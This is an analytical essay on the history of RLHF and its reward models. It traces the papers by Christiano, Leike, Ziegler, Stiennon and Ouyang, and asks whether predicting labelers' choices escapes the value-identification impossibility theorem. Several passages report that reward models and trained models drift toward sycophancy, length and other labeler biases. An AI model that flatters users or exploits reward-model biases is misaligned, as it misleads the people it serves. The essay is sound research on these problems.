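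Leike and colleagues recognized that feedback needs interpretation. They report that people generally do badly at training agents with numerical rewards, partly because the rewards people give depend on what the agent is already doing. In the long run they wanted algorithms that adapt to the way people give feedback. But they saw that an algorithm cannot learn to interpret feedback from feedback it cannot yet interpret, so they proposed starting with well-established kinds, such as comparisons and demonstrations, and using these to teach the machine about others. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's suggestion of supplying a small set of assumptions and letting the machine learn the rest. Leike and colleagues, however, present it as an engineering problem, and their evidence comes from experiments in which people trained learning agents.

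Theory did help them describe the goal. They credited CIRL with two insights that motivated their agenda: that an agent can pursue a reward function it cannot observe directly, and that a central difficulty is finding efficient ways to communicate a user's intentions. They expected less from Soares and Fallenstein's research agenda on the mathematical foundations of agents. For the time being, they regarded its answers as "intuition pumps" for practical questions, because even a complete formal solution would still have to be transferred to real agents.

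### Why Christiano chose human evaluation

In 2023 Christiano published an account of why he had worked on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He said that since 2015 he had thought the simplest plausible strategies for aligning AI involved people evaluating a model's actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems. The evaluators would rate each action by how much they expected to like its consequences, and training would make highly rated actions more likely. He contrasted this with trying to formally specify the human utility function.

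A machine trained this way does not have to work out a person's values from past choices, because the person applies those values while evaluating. Christiano expected simple versions to run into trouble, and possibly to be unworkable, but for other reasons: consequences are hard to evaluate, and a capable system might behave well until it could cause harm too quickly for anyone to correct it. The first problem does overlap with value-inference theory, since people who misjudge consequences in the same way will produce systematically wrong labels. But Christiano preferred to help people evaluate better rather than model their errors and correct for them.

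Before 2017, the objection Christiano met most often was about cost. Most of the machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human evaluations, so they were not interested in the deeper difficulties that would arise if it worked. The 2017 experiments addressed this objection with agents that learned complex tasks from human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment. Christiano had considered using simulated feedback, which would have shown that the amount required was practical, but his manager at OpenAI, Dario Amodei, convinced him that real human feedback would be more compelling.

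Christiano also wanted RLHF as a foundation for more ambitious methods. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue before a human judge, and in iterated amplification, people use AI systems to help with tasks they could not manage alone. Both involve learning from expensive human judgments, so researchers had to get that kind of learning to work first. He also thought that arguments about how a method would eventually fail would persuade few people until someone had built it and observed how it failed.

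He says bluntly that much earlier alignment research addresses parts of problems that RLHF solves, or matters only if RLHF needs a prohibitive number of human labels, and that it misses the important ways in which RLHF fails. He does not name the work he has in mind, so it is unclear whether he would include the impossibility theorem. Still, his considered judgment is that some existing theory addressed the wrong difficulties, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he had never come across it.

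Christiano's account of his motives calls for some caution because it is retrospective and he was defending RLHF against critics who thought the research had done harm. But his earlier writing supports him on this point. In 2015 he already favoured systems that researchers could build and test at once, and the RLHF project two years later fits that priority.

### What RLHF inherited

Christiano and colleagues say in their 2017 paper that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as work by Akrour and colleagues in 2012 and 2014. Akrour's work was in preference-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from people's rankings of its behaviour. The tasks were small, and the continuous ones had at most four degrees of freedom. The reward was a weighted sum of features that a programmer had chosen, so the algorithm only had to learn the weights. Christiano and colleagues replaced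 the weighted sum with a neural network and moved to Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom.

Akrour and colleagues asked people to compare whole attempts at a task. By using short clips instead, Christiano and colleagues (2017) collected about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times as much human time. They took their way of asking for comparisons largely from Wilson and colleagues (2012), who assumed that a person judges behaviour by how close it comes to some unknown target behaviour. Wilson's group inferred that target with Bayesian statistics and tested the method on simulated answers drawn from the same statistical model, so their assumption about people was bound to hold in the test. Christiano's group ran a harder test by using real people, but still measured success by performance on the task.

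The formula for turning choices into scores came from the statistics and psychology of choice. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, extended it when they moved the method to language models. They asked labelers to pick the best of four texts, to spread the cost of reading the prompt over more options. Their reward model gave text b the probability

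P(b) = exp(r_b) / (exp(r_1) + exp(r_2) + exp(r_3) + exp(r_4))

where r is a text's score. With two texts this is the Bradley-Terry formula. With more it is the general form of the Luce-Shepard choice rule, and it contains a further assumption about people: that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. Suppose labelers choose text A over text B 73% of the time, with scores of 2 and 1. If we add a near copy of A, also with a score of 2, the formula predicts that B's share will fall from 27% to 16%. But the labelers who preferred B to A would presumably prefer it to the copy as well, and B should keep its 27%.

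The example shows that people can use a practical formula without having any reason to examine the theory of human choice built into it. IRL researchers who assume noisy rationality use the same exponential rule. RLHF and IRL therefore resemble each other partly because both borrowed from older work on choice, and the resemblance is weak evidence that one influenced the other.

By 2020 the team was instead tracing its approach to reward modeling to learning to rank, the branch of information retrieval that trains search engines to order their results. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) makes this attribution. Researchers in learning to rank had used explicit ratings since at least the late 1980s, and later used clicks. Ziegler and colleagues penalized the model for drifting from its starting point, a method they took from Jaques and colleagues'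 work on generating music and dialogue. They also mention a machine translation study that used several error models to approximate how people give feedback, so they knew about modelling human error from language research as well as from IRL.

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the method's ancestry much further back, to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised people to weigh how good or bad an outcome is together with its probability. Jeremy Bentham later argued that one could weigh all of life's pleasures and pains, and Frank Ramsey's *Truth and Probability* (1931) made the idea quantitative. "Reward" came from the psychology of animal learning, where it measured how good an action is. The mathematics for maximizing reward over time came from control theory.

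Lambert and colleagues argue that RLHF inherited assumptions along with these tools, and they warn that assumptions carried over from older technologies can become blind spots. One assumption is that preferences exist and can all be measured. Another is that a higher reward means better behaviour. The second is reasonable when an engineer is minimising a physical system's energy use, because there is a definite optimum. It is less reasonable for a chatbot, because a model of human preferences cannot identify one answer as the best possible.

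Economists had already raised doubts about some of these assumptions. Lambert and colleagues cite Albert Hirschman, who pointed out in 1984 that people have preferences about their own preferences, which makes them very hard to measure. They also cite work suggesting that preferences may be a convenient way to summarize habits, norms and legal constraints, rather than something people have. RLHF's reward models reflect neither these doubts nor the impossibility theorem. A divide between engineers and alignment theorists would not explain why the economists' doubts also went unused. Both the theorem and the economists' work cast doubt on a measurement without offering another that an engineer could run.

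### The citation record

The table shows how four papers that shaped RLHF treat Ng and Russell's work on IRL, the paper that introduced CIRL, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

| Paper | Ng and Russell | CIRL | Armstrong and Mindermann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Cited as an approach for tasks people can demonstrate | Cited as a framework that could include the method | Published too late to cite |
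| Leike and colleagues, 2018 | Cited several times | Discussed in its own subsection | Cited once, against IRL in full generality |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Absent from the introduction, methods and experiments | Absent from the same parts | Absent from the same parts |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Not cited | Not cited | Not cited |

The change between 2018 and 2019 coincides with a change of subject. The earlier papers are about agents that act in games and simulated environments, where IRL is an obvious alternative. The later ones are about writing, and they compare their method with ways of summarizing and translating text. Few people would try to train a summarizer by inferring the reward function of a person who writes summaries, so there was less need to explain why the later papers did not use IRL.

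Stiennon and colleagues do cite some theory in their 2020 paper. In a sentence about future work, they cite another 2020 paper, by Jeon, Milli and Dragan, as an example of methods beyond binary comparisons. It proposes a single formalism for learning rewards from many kinds of human behaviour. Stiennon and colleagues' paper and the 2019 paper also both cite Leike and colleagues' agenda, which refers to the theorem, so a reader could have reached the impossibility result by following two citations.

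The missing citation is poor evidence of ignorance, since Christiano, who led the team that wrote the 2020 paper, had made the impossibility argument himself five years earlier. The omission does suggest that the team saw no need to answer the theorem before claiming that their method worked. Researchers usually cite work that they build on, compete with or expect readers to raise, and by 2020 the theorem was apparently none of these for a paper about summaries.

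Ziegler and colleagues omitted the theory but still ran into the problem it describes. Their labelers favoured summaries that copied whole sentences, possibly because copied text is quick to check for accuracy. They describe a mismatch between the quality they wanted the model to learn and what the labelers evaluated. Noisy rationality leaves out this kind of systematic error, which they found by looking at the summaries.

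Four papers are too few to measure how separate the two fields became. Lambert and colleagues make the broader claim, which Lambert repeats in his textbook, that RLHF's engineering path explains why its literature rarely mentions IRL. They work in the area and their judgment is informed, but they do not count citations or compare explanations. A proper test would compare hundreds of RLHF papers with similar papers on other ways of training language models, and distinguish citations of work that affected a method from those that only acknowledge related work.

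### From research team to product

RLHF might have separated from value-inference theory later, when product teams took over a method that researchers had designed with the theory in mind. Readers can check the timing against Christiano's account.

Christiano planned a language-model version soon after the 2017 project. That year Alec Radford helped him build a prototype using an older kind of neural network, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team, which refined the method until it seemed ready for production. Some members then began applying it to products. Ryan Lowe eventually led that effort, which became a separate team. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return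 to theory, and Leike took over his team.

The papers that lack these citations were published before the handover, Ziegler and colleagues' in 2019 and Stiennon and colleagues' in 2020. Christiano co-authored both before he left. By then the team had already settled on a reward model that fits human comparisons without a detailed account of human error. Product teams inherited this choice and may have had little reason to revisit it.

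Leike's arrival also makes it harder to argue that knowledge of the theory left OpenAI with Christiano. Leike, who took over the research team, had been the first author of the agenda that cites the theorem. OpenAI therefore had research leaders who knew the theorem both before and after Christiano left, which suggests that knowing it was not enough to change reward models.

It is more plausible that people who adopted the method later didn't know the theory. Ziegler and colleagues released code for training reward models and language models, along with some of their human labels, and Stiennon and colleagues released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. An engineer could learn the method from these materials and reproduce the loss function without reading about when a reward function is identifiable. This may help explain why the gap persisted, since new users got a working procedure without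 the discussions that had surrounded it in 2017 and 2018.

### Would RLHF have arrived anyway?

If RLHF depended on a few people who cared about AI alignment, their personal judgments would explain much of its design. But if others would have built it anyway, the explanation should rest more on features that any such project would share, such as cheap comparisons and existing ranking methods. Christiano and several readers argued about whether others would have built it in the discussion of his 2023 account, though they were mainly concerned with whether his work had sped up dangerous progress in AI.

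Christiano thought someone was certain to develop RLHF eventually, and that this became more certain as language models grew more useful. His team started before the method mattered much commercially, and others would have done the work once it did. He thought John Schulman's team, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have turned to language models after GPT-3 and produced RLHF or something equally good, because Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning. If the field had gone without RLHF, he thought the most likely reason would have been that cruder alternatives worked just as well.

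One commenter disputed nearly all of this. He argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that no lab focused on AI capabilities had set up its own version in the time between them. Anthropic had one, but he discounted it because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He also did not accept Schulman as an independent example, because Schulman was also motivated by safety. He wanted to see RLHF teams that had not been influenced by Christiano's work or opinions.

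They also disagreed about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success. Christiano gave more weight to its chat format, its easy public access and the general progress in language models since GPT-3. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. The commenter doubted that anyone could have produced such dialogues as easily or used them to control a chatbot as precisely. He later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved erratically in early 2023. He believed, based on another user's guess, that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Another commenter replied that Sydney seemed to have been poorly trained in other ways, because it repeated itself more than earlier models also trained without RLHF.

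The papers contain some of the evidence that Christiano's critic asked for. In 2019 Böhm and colleagues, working outside OpenAI, learned a reward function from human ratings of 2,500 news summaries and used it to train a summarizer with reinforcement learning. People preferred its summaries to those of a system trained on ROUGE, a standard automatic measure based on word overlap. Ziegler and colleagues describe this as concurrent with their work. Other researchers had already used human feedback to train translation and dialogue systems, and Akrour and Wilson had published the main elements of the 2017 method in 2012.

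This favours Christiano on whether the method would have appeared, but it is weaker evidence about when. Böhm and colleagues worked two years after the 2017 paper and on a single task, so their project does not show that anyone else was about to train a general assistant this way. Christiano himself found one argument against his impact fairly compelling. Most of the techniques he had hoped to build on RLHF did not work well with GPT-3 and seemed to need stronger models, so researchers could have worked on something else while others developed RLHF. He had expected debate and related methods to become interesting with models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need.

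RLHF could also have come out of search ranking, summarization, translation or preference-based reinforcement learning. These fields had their own ways of handling human judgments and little reason to ask whether behaviour alone determines a person's values. If one of them had produced RLHF first, the method would probably have had even less contact with value-inference theory, because Christiano's team began with people who knew the impossibility argument and took the alignment problem seriously.

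## Does predicting labelers' judgments avoid the problem?

People who knew the impossibility theorem could reasonably have left reward models alone if they thought the theorem did not apply to such models. The theorem is about values, which nobody can observe directly. A reward model predicts which of two answers a labeler will pick, which engineers can observe. They hold back some comparisons during training and count how many the finished model predicts correctly. This is ordinary supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers. A restaurant can predict tomorrow's cake orders without knowing whether its customers love cake or eat it out of habit. On this view, an engineer training a reward model does not need to know what labelers value.

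This would also explain why practitioners borrowed the Bradley-Terry formula. It predicts choices, so held-out comparisons can show that a fitted version is wrong. Attributing the same choices partly to values and partly to mistakes adds no prediction that anyone could test this way.

### How well reward models predict labelers

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups. They trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth, rotating the group they left out. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by labelers in the left-out group. Two labelers who compared the same answers agreed about 73% of the time.

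These figures are almost equal, but a perfect model could be right more often than two labelers agree. Suppose every pair of answers split the labelers 84 to 16. Two labelers would then agree on 73% of pairs (0.84 × 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.16), while a model that always chose the majority's answer would be right 84% of the time. If labelers were instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, two of them could still agree on 73% of pairs, but no model could be right more often than that. Ignoring ties, the true limit is between 73% and 84%. The reward models had therefore learned much of what was predictable about the labelers, though perhaps not all of it.

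Better predictions do not necessarily bring a model closer to what labelers value. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models on comparisons released by Anthropic. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none reached 0.74. They then added four measurements of each answer: its length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how closely it matched the prompt. The best model's score rose to 0.84. A measurement such as length can improve predictions whether labelers value length or mistake it for quality.

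Reward models also make systematic errors in predicting the judgments themselves. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that, on pairs of answers designed to isolate a single suspect feature, reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4% of evaluations. More labels can correct errors like these, but not errors that the human judges share.

### Intentions and the preference payload

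Developers sometimes described their target as a user's intentions rather than labelers' judgments. Leike and colleagues assumed that a machine could learn those intentions, and they restricted the problem to one machine and one user. They set aside what they called the "preference payload", which included whose preferences a system should follow, how to trade off different people's preferences, and when the system should disobey. They claimed that their method would work with any ethical outlook or legal framework, given enough feedback.

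Setting the payload aside removes many ethical and political questions, but a machine with a single user still has to distinguish that user's intentions from their mistakes, which is the problem the theorem raises. Leike and colleagues claim that with unlimited data from the right distribution, a large enough model could learn the correct reward function, in the extreme case by using a lookup table. Such a table could reproduce the user's feedback perfectly, but it would be wrong about the user's intentions wherever the feedback was wrong about them.

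They also argue that a suitable reward function must exist wherever acceptable behaviour is possible, because one could reward only acceptable behaviour. They acknowledge that a machine might need too much data to learn this function. The theorem implies that even unlimited feedback might not identify it.

Ouyang and colleagues also start from users' intentions, citing Leike and colleagues, but they describe their result more narrowly. They say their procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". This is the clearest statement of the judgment-prediction view, but it came well after the practice began. The 2017 system already predicted people's choices, whatever its designers hoped those choices would reveal.

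### Whom InstructGPT was aligned to

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked outputs and wrote answers to sensitive prompts. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and looked for roughly 75% agreement. Nineteen of the labelers later answered an anonymous survey, of whom 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35.

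Screening labelers for agreement affects what the reward model learns. If the researchers had a bias, they would tend to hire labelers who shared it, and the resulting agreement would look like reliability. To save money, they also had only one person label most comparisons, which made disagreements harder to find.

The labelers tried to infer what strangers wanted from their prompts. They skipped prompts that were very unclear, and they could not see how the answers would be used. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that other people also shaped the data. The researchers wrote the labeling instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, and for most of the project these customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees. A customer's interests might also differ from those of its users. For example, a company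 may want people to spend as long as possible on its platform. Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

The labels also depended on the instructions. The researchers told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". They therefore knowingly trained the reward model on different judgments from the ones they considered most important. Using the evaluation priorities in training would have meant deciding when the model should refuse a request, which they left to future work.

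These disclaimers support the explanation, because a theorem about what people value does not contradict a claim to have predicted a particular group's judgments under particular instructions, but they also show how narrow that claim is.

### Labeling as a policy

In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, a labeler's situation is a prompt with two answers, and the action is to choose one. The labeler's policy gives the probability of each choice. A perfect reward model would contain this whole policy, so it would give an engineer the same information that the theorem assumes the observer already has.

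The three accounts of the person who always picks cake apply equally to labelers. Nobody seriously suspects labelers of choosing the worse answer on purpose, but the scores depend on assuming that they don't. If we reversed the Bradley-Terry formula so that it treated lower-scored answers as more likely to be chosen, training would give every score the opposite sign and fit the comparisons just as well.

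A partial bias is more plausible. Suppose answer A is worth 1.0 to the labelers and answer B is worth 1.6, but A is longer and they add 0.9 to it for its length. They then compare 1.9 with 1.6, and A wins 1 / (1 + exp(1.6 − 1.9)), or 57%, of the comparisons. Without the bias it would win 35%. Someone who sees only the 57% learns that

(value of A − value of B) + bias toward A = 0.3

This is one equation with two unknowns, and it has infinitely many solutions. Four of them are shown here.

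| Bias toward A | Value of A minus value of B | Better answer | Predicted wins for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.6 | B | 57% |
| 0.3 | 0 | Neither | 57% |
| 0 | 0.3 | A | 57% |
| −0.5 | 0.8 | A | 57% |

Ordinary reward model training in effect adopts the third row, although collecting more comparisons between A and B would never provide evidence for that row over the others.

Comparing other answers helps only in part. When two answers are both long or both short, the bias adds the same amount to each and cancels out, so the labelers' choices show which one they value more. But how the long answers as a group compare with the short ones remains unknown. Similarly, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that when a user makes a false claim, only comparisons between an answer that agrees with the claim and one that corrects it can shift the reward for agreement relative to correction.

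*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves a general version of this result. It studies direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a language model to comparisons without training a separate reward model. In the paper's version of DPO, each labeler has a personal bias that is added to the reward of any answer with a certain attribute, such as length or formatting. If we raise the reward of every answer with the attribute and lower every labeler's bias by the same amount, all the predicted choices stay the same.

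Their theorem also shows that judgments from several labelers, however many there are, can reveal how their biases differ but not the group's average bias. Suppose a second labeler values A and B as the first does but adds only 0.4 for length, and so chooses A 45% of the time. If the two labelers judge the same comparisons, the data show that the first favours length by 0.5 more than the second, but not whether their biases are 0.9 and 0.4 or 0.5 and zero.

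### What would separate value from bias

An experimenter could find the bias in the example by also assuming that filler adds no value. Suppose she pads answer B with filler until it is as long as A. Labelers choose the padded version over the original 71% of the time, which corresponds to a bias of 0.9. Subtracting this from the 0.3 that favoured A leaves B ahead by 0.6, which is correct.

If the filler contained reassurance worth 0.2 to readers, the true bias would be 0.7 and B's lead only 0.4. Treating filler as worthless is reasonable, but that assumption comes from the experimenter rather than the data. Ferrara and colleagues face the same choice when they correct for bias. By default, they keep the attribute as common as it was in the starting model's answers, but a developer can instead set a target, such as having the attribute in half of all answers. They call this choice "a normative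 decision".

When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, for example, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, meaning honesty about uncertainty. They could recognize the hedging as a mistake because they knew what they had wanted and that the pumpkin would probably explode. The labelers' comparisons would have been the same if they had simply liked hedged answers.

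A labeler's bias may also change as they work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a labeler's state during annotation distort the labels and whether the distortion persists through training. Lambert's textbook chapter *The Nature of Preferences* notes that preferences can change while someone labels many examples in a row, even though training treats the labels as independent. If labelers relied more on length late in a session, comparing early and late labels could reveal the change, but concluding that the early labels were better would require a further assumption.

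In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose a broader assumption, resource rationality, under which people make sensible use of limited time and attention. On this view, a hurried labeler treats length as a quick sign of effort and would rely on it less after reading both answers carefully. A machine could therefore give more weight to choices that people made after longer thought. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this assumption may succeed where a preference for simple explanations fails, because it favors explanations in which people are pursuing something sensible. It is a promising way to restrict the planner, but it may not catch every bias. Some prejudices survive long deliberation, and a machine that gave more weight to slow choices would learn those prejudices as values.

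### When the difference matters

The difference between judgment and value matters little when the goal is to predict the judgment. Lambert gives the example of two AI-written poems about an optimistic goldfish, where no fact determines which is better. A greeting-card company that wants poems its customers will choose only needs to predict their choices. If customers are biased toward rhyme, the company can treat that as a taste rather than an error.

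The difference matters more when a developer trains a language model to maximize the score. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the optimal model multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score / β), where β is the penalty's weight, and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often, β is 0.1, and A's score is 0.3 higher than B's. The trained model then writes A about 20 times as often as B, because exp(0.3 / 0.1) is about 20. If the scores had matched what the labelers value, it would write B about 400 times as often as A. A bias that raised the share of comparisons that A wins from 35% to 57% would therefore change the model from almost always writing B to almost always writing A.

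Real training does not reach this optimum exactly, but Ferrara and colleagues found a comparable effect. They ended each answer in a dataset with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race, and simulated 60 labelers who on average favoured certain names. A model that started out equally likely to use either kind of name ended up using the favoured kind with probability 0.96. Their correction removed 81% to 95% of this shift.

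They also used judgments from 227 real people, and there the correction removed about half of the increase in answer length that ordinary training caused. This result is harder to interpret than the simulation's because nobody knows how much of the real labelers' preference for longer answers was a mistake. In the simulation, they knew how much bias to remove because they had planted it.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion using economic theory. In Gans's model, RLHF raises quality when the objective is stable and the learned reward matches it. When the reward departs from true quality, training can amplify the discrepancy. A small error in predicting value may do little harm when people use the prediction only as information, but much more when a machine optimizes for it.

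The difference also grows when training produces answers that labelers cannot judge well. OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's labelers to skip tasks they lacked the expertise to judge, so the reward model had to extrapolate from tasks they understood. If they had judged the difficult tasks anyway, they might have preferred a confident explanation to a correct one. Leike and colleagues assume that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. When people cannot evaluate a result unaided, the researchers propose giving them help from AI systems trained on simpler tasks. This could reduce the bias without anyone measuring it.

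### How people describe the target

A prediction of labelers' choices can easily be described as more than that. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most do not define values and use preferences as a stand-in. A reader could then mistake a claim about the choices of a few dozen contractors for a claim about what people care about. The theorem does apply to the second kind of claim.

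Descriptions of RLHF from 2026 vary in how much they claim. Lambert writes that practitioners try to maximize a model's performance on specific skills rather than measure how well it matches specific values. This is close to Ouyang and colleagues' caution, and it makes the theorem largely irrelevant. Gans, by contrast, introduces RLHF as the process that makes a language model's outputs honest, helpful and harmless. An answer can be dishonest without a labeler noticing, so his description is right only if labelers' judgments track whether answers are in fact honest.

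Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how it wants its Claude models to behave, gives people a standard for checking judgments. In one experiment, Google's Gemma model chose between answers using the constitution as a guide, and researchers fitted a reward model to its choices. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports that the fitted reward increased with sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, although the constitution explicitly discourages it. The choices alone would be consistent with an evaluator that valued sycophancy, so people can recognize the error only by comparing the choices with the constitution.

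The researchers then fitted another version in which behaviours they considered undesirable could not raise the score. That constraint builds a normative assumption into the reward model.

### Norms instead of preferences

Labelers' judgments might be the wrong target even if labelers never made mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow the norms appropriate to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those norms. For example, a patient may prefer to hear that a mole is harmless, but the norms of medicine require a doctor to recommend a test if the mole looks suspicious.

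They argue in part that people construct preferences from reasons and values. A preference ranks two options without recording why. One labeler may choose an answer because it is honest and another because it is kind, and the two reasons will lead to different choices when honesty and kindness conflict. A machine that learns only the rankings may therefore extend them to new cases in ways the labelers would reject.

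They also doubt that people can always rank their options. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may think neither option is better, yet not consider them equally good. If people split evenly on such a choice, the Bradley-Terry formula gives both options the same score. It then implies that a slightly higher income in either country should make that country the preferred choice, but someone torn between freedom and security need not agree. Preferences also change over time and between contexts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that reward learning is suitable only for narrow tasks and for contexts where people are willing to trade off their values against one another.

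One reply is that RLHF already uses role-specific norms to some extent. In the final evaluations of InstructGPT, labelers were instructed to decide borderline cases by considering which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. Their answers are partly judgments about how a good assistant behaves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that applied methods confuse judgments about particular norms with people's overall preferences. But a developer could address this by describing the labels more accurately and collecting separate labels for each norm, while keeping much of the training process.

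Defenders of reward modeling could also treat norms as another kind of preference for the reward model to learn. Since Leike and colleagues intended their method to work with any ethical outlook, a developer could ask labelers which answer better satisfies an agreed standard. This is a good reply for a narrow role with a clear standard, but it is weaker for a general assistant. Honesty, kindness and usefulness would still have to be measured on one scale, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that people can always do this.

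Adopting norms would not solve the identification problem either. Someone has to judge whether an answer satisfies the norm, and a labeler who takes length as a sign of effort may also take it as a sign of helpfulness. The values of 1.0 and 1.6 in the earlier example could measure how helpful the two answers are by an agreed standard, and the extra 0.9 for length would be equally hard to detect from comparisons. A published norm does make some mistakes easier to argue about, because it is much easier to show labelers that an answer full of filler is not concise than to convince them that they do not really prefer the longer answer.

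## Did early success make the theory unnecessary?

By 2022, reward models had helped to train simulated robots, game-playing agents, summarizers and a general assistant, while researchers were still testing goal inference on small puzzles. Engineers have less reason to worry about an objection to a method that works, which may explain why practitioners did not use the theory. But this success does not show that they were right, because a method can succeed on every task people have tried and still have the flaw the theory describes.

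### The first experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested their 2017 system on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Each task already had a programmed reward, such as the game's score, which they hid from the agent and used to measure its success. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and compared pairs of clips, taking three to five seconds per pair. The comparisons took between 30 minutes and five hours per task. The researchers also trained comparison agents, some on the hidden reward and others on answers from a program that always chose the clip with more reward.

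On the robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful. With 1,400 of the program's answers, agents did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward later.

The Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. On *Space Invaders* and *Breakout*, agents never matched those trained on the true score, even when the program supplied the answers. On *Qbert*, the agent that learned from people failed to get past the first level, possibly because the short clips were confusing. Human feedback worked better on *Enduro*, a racing game in which an agent exploring at random rarely passes another car. The contractors rewarded any progress toward passing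 one, and the agent they trained beat the one trained on the score.

The method was meant for tasks with no programmed reward. In under an hour, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips and land upright, using 900 comparisons they made themselves.

These experiments had weaknesses. Each result with human feedback came from a single run, and one of the researchers supplied the feedback for two of the robotics tasks. But they answered the objection that human evaluation would cost too much. For one Atari game, five hours of labour at the US minimum wage cost about $36 and the computing about $25. The researchers concluded that reducing the number of labels further already brought diminishing returns.

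### Why a crude error model was enough

The 2017 reward model assumed that people answered at random 10% of the time. If the Bradley-Terry formula gives clip A a probability p of winning, the adjusted probability is

P(A over B) = 0.9p + 0.05

because a random answer picks A half the time. The adjustment mainly limits the damage from slips. Suppose A's score is 8 points higher than B's and a distracted contractor picks B. The plain formula gives that choice a probability of about 0.0003, for a loss of 8.0. The adjusted formula gives it a probability of about 0.05, for a loss of 3.0. A single slip therefore puts much less pressure on training to shrink A's lead.

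Random slips also don't change which clip ranks higher. If careful contractors would choose clip A 80% of the time, making a tenth of the answers random lowers this to 77%. More random answers would bring it closer to 50%, but never below. A bias that most contractors share can push it below 50%, and the 10% allowance doesn't correct for that.

The 2017 tasks gave contractors few opportunities for harmful bias. The contractors knew the goal from the description and could usually see from a clip whether a robot was moving forward. When their answers departed systematically from the hidden reward, this sometimes helped. For example, Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to prefer clips in which a robot called Ant was standing upright, and the resulting agent clearly outperformed the one that learned from a program's answers based on the hidden reward.

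The benchmark experiments tested whether a machine could recover a goal that the researchers had chosen and the contractors knew. The impossibility theorem concerns cases where nobody can state the person's reward function in advance and check the machine's answer against it.

### Summaries and instructions

Summarization has no programmed score to recover. Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and had labelers compare the results with summaries by the people who had written the posts. A model with 1.3 billion parameters first learned to imitate those human summaries and was then trained on human feedback. Labelers preferred its summaries to the human ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate. Human feedback improved the summaries more than a tenfold increase in size did.

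Stiennon and colleagues dropped the 10% allowance for random answers and instead gave labelers detailed instructions and regular feedback. On a sample of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues also checked the effect of summary length. Models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, and length accounted for about a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model's advantage over an imitation-trained model of the same size. After the researchers controlled for length, labelers still preferred the feedback model's summaries to those written by the original posters about 65% of the time. It is harder to say whether the part of the advantage due to length was a bias, since a longer summary can cover more of the post, and the researchers call the trade-off between length and coverage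 arbitrary.

Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. An InstructGPT model as large as GPT-3 won 85% of comparisons against it, and 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt that helped it follow instructions. Some of this improvement came from training on example answers that labelers had written. InstructGPT also won 73% of comparisons against a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on those examples, which is a better test of the reward model's contribution.

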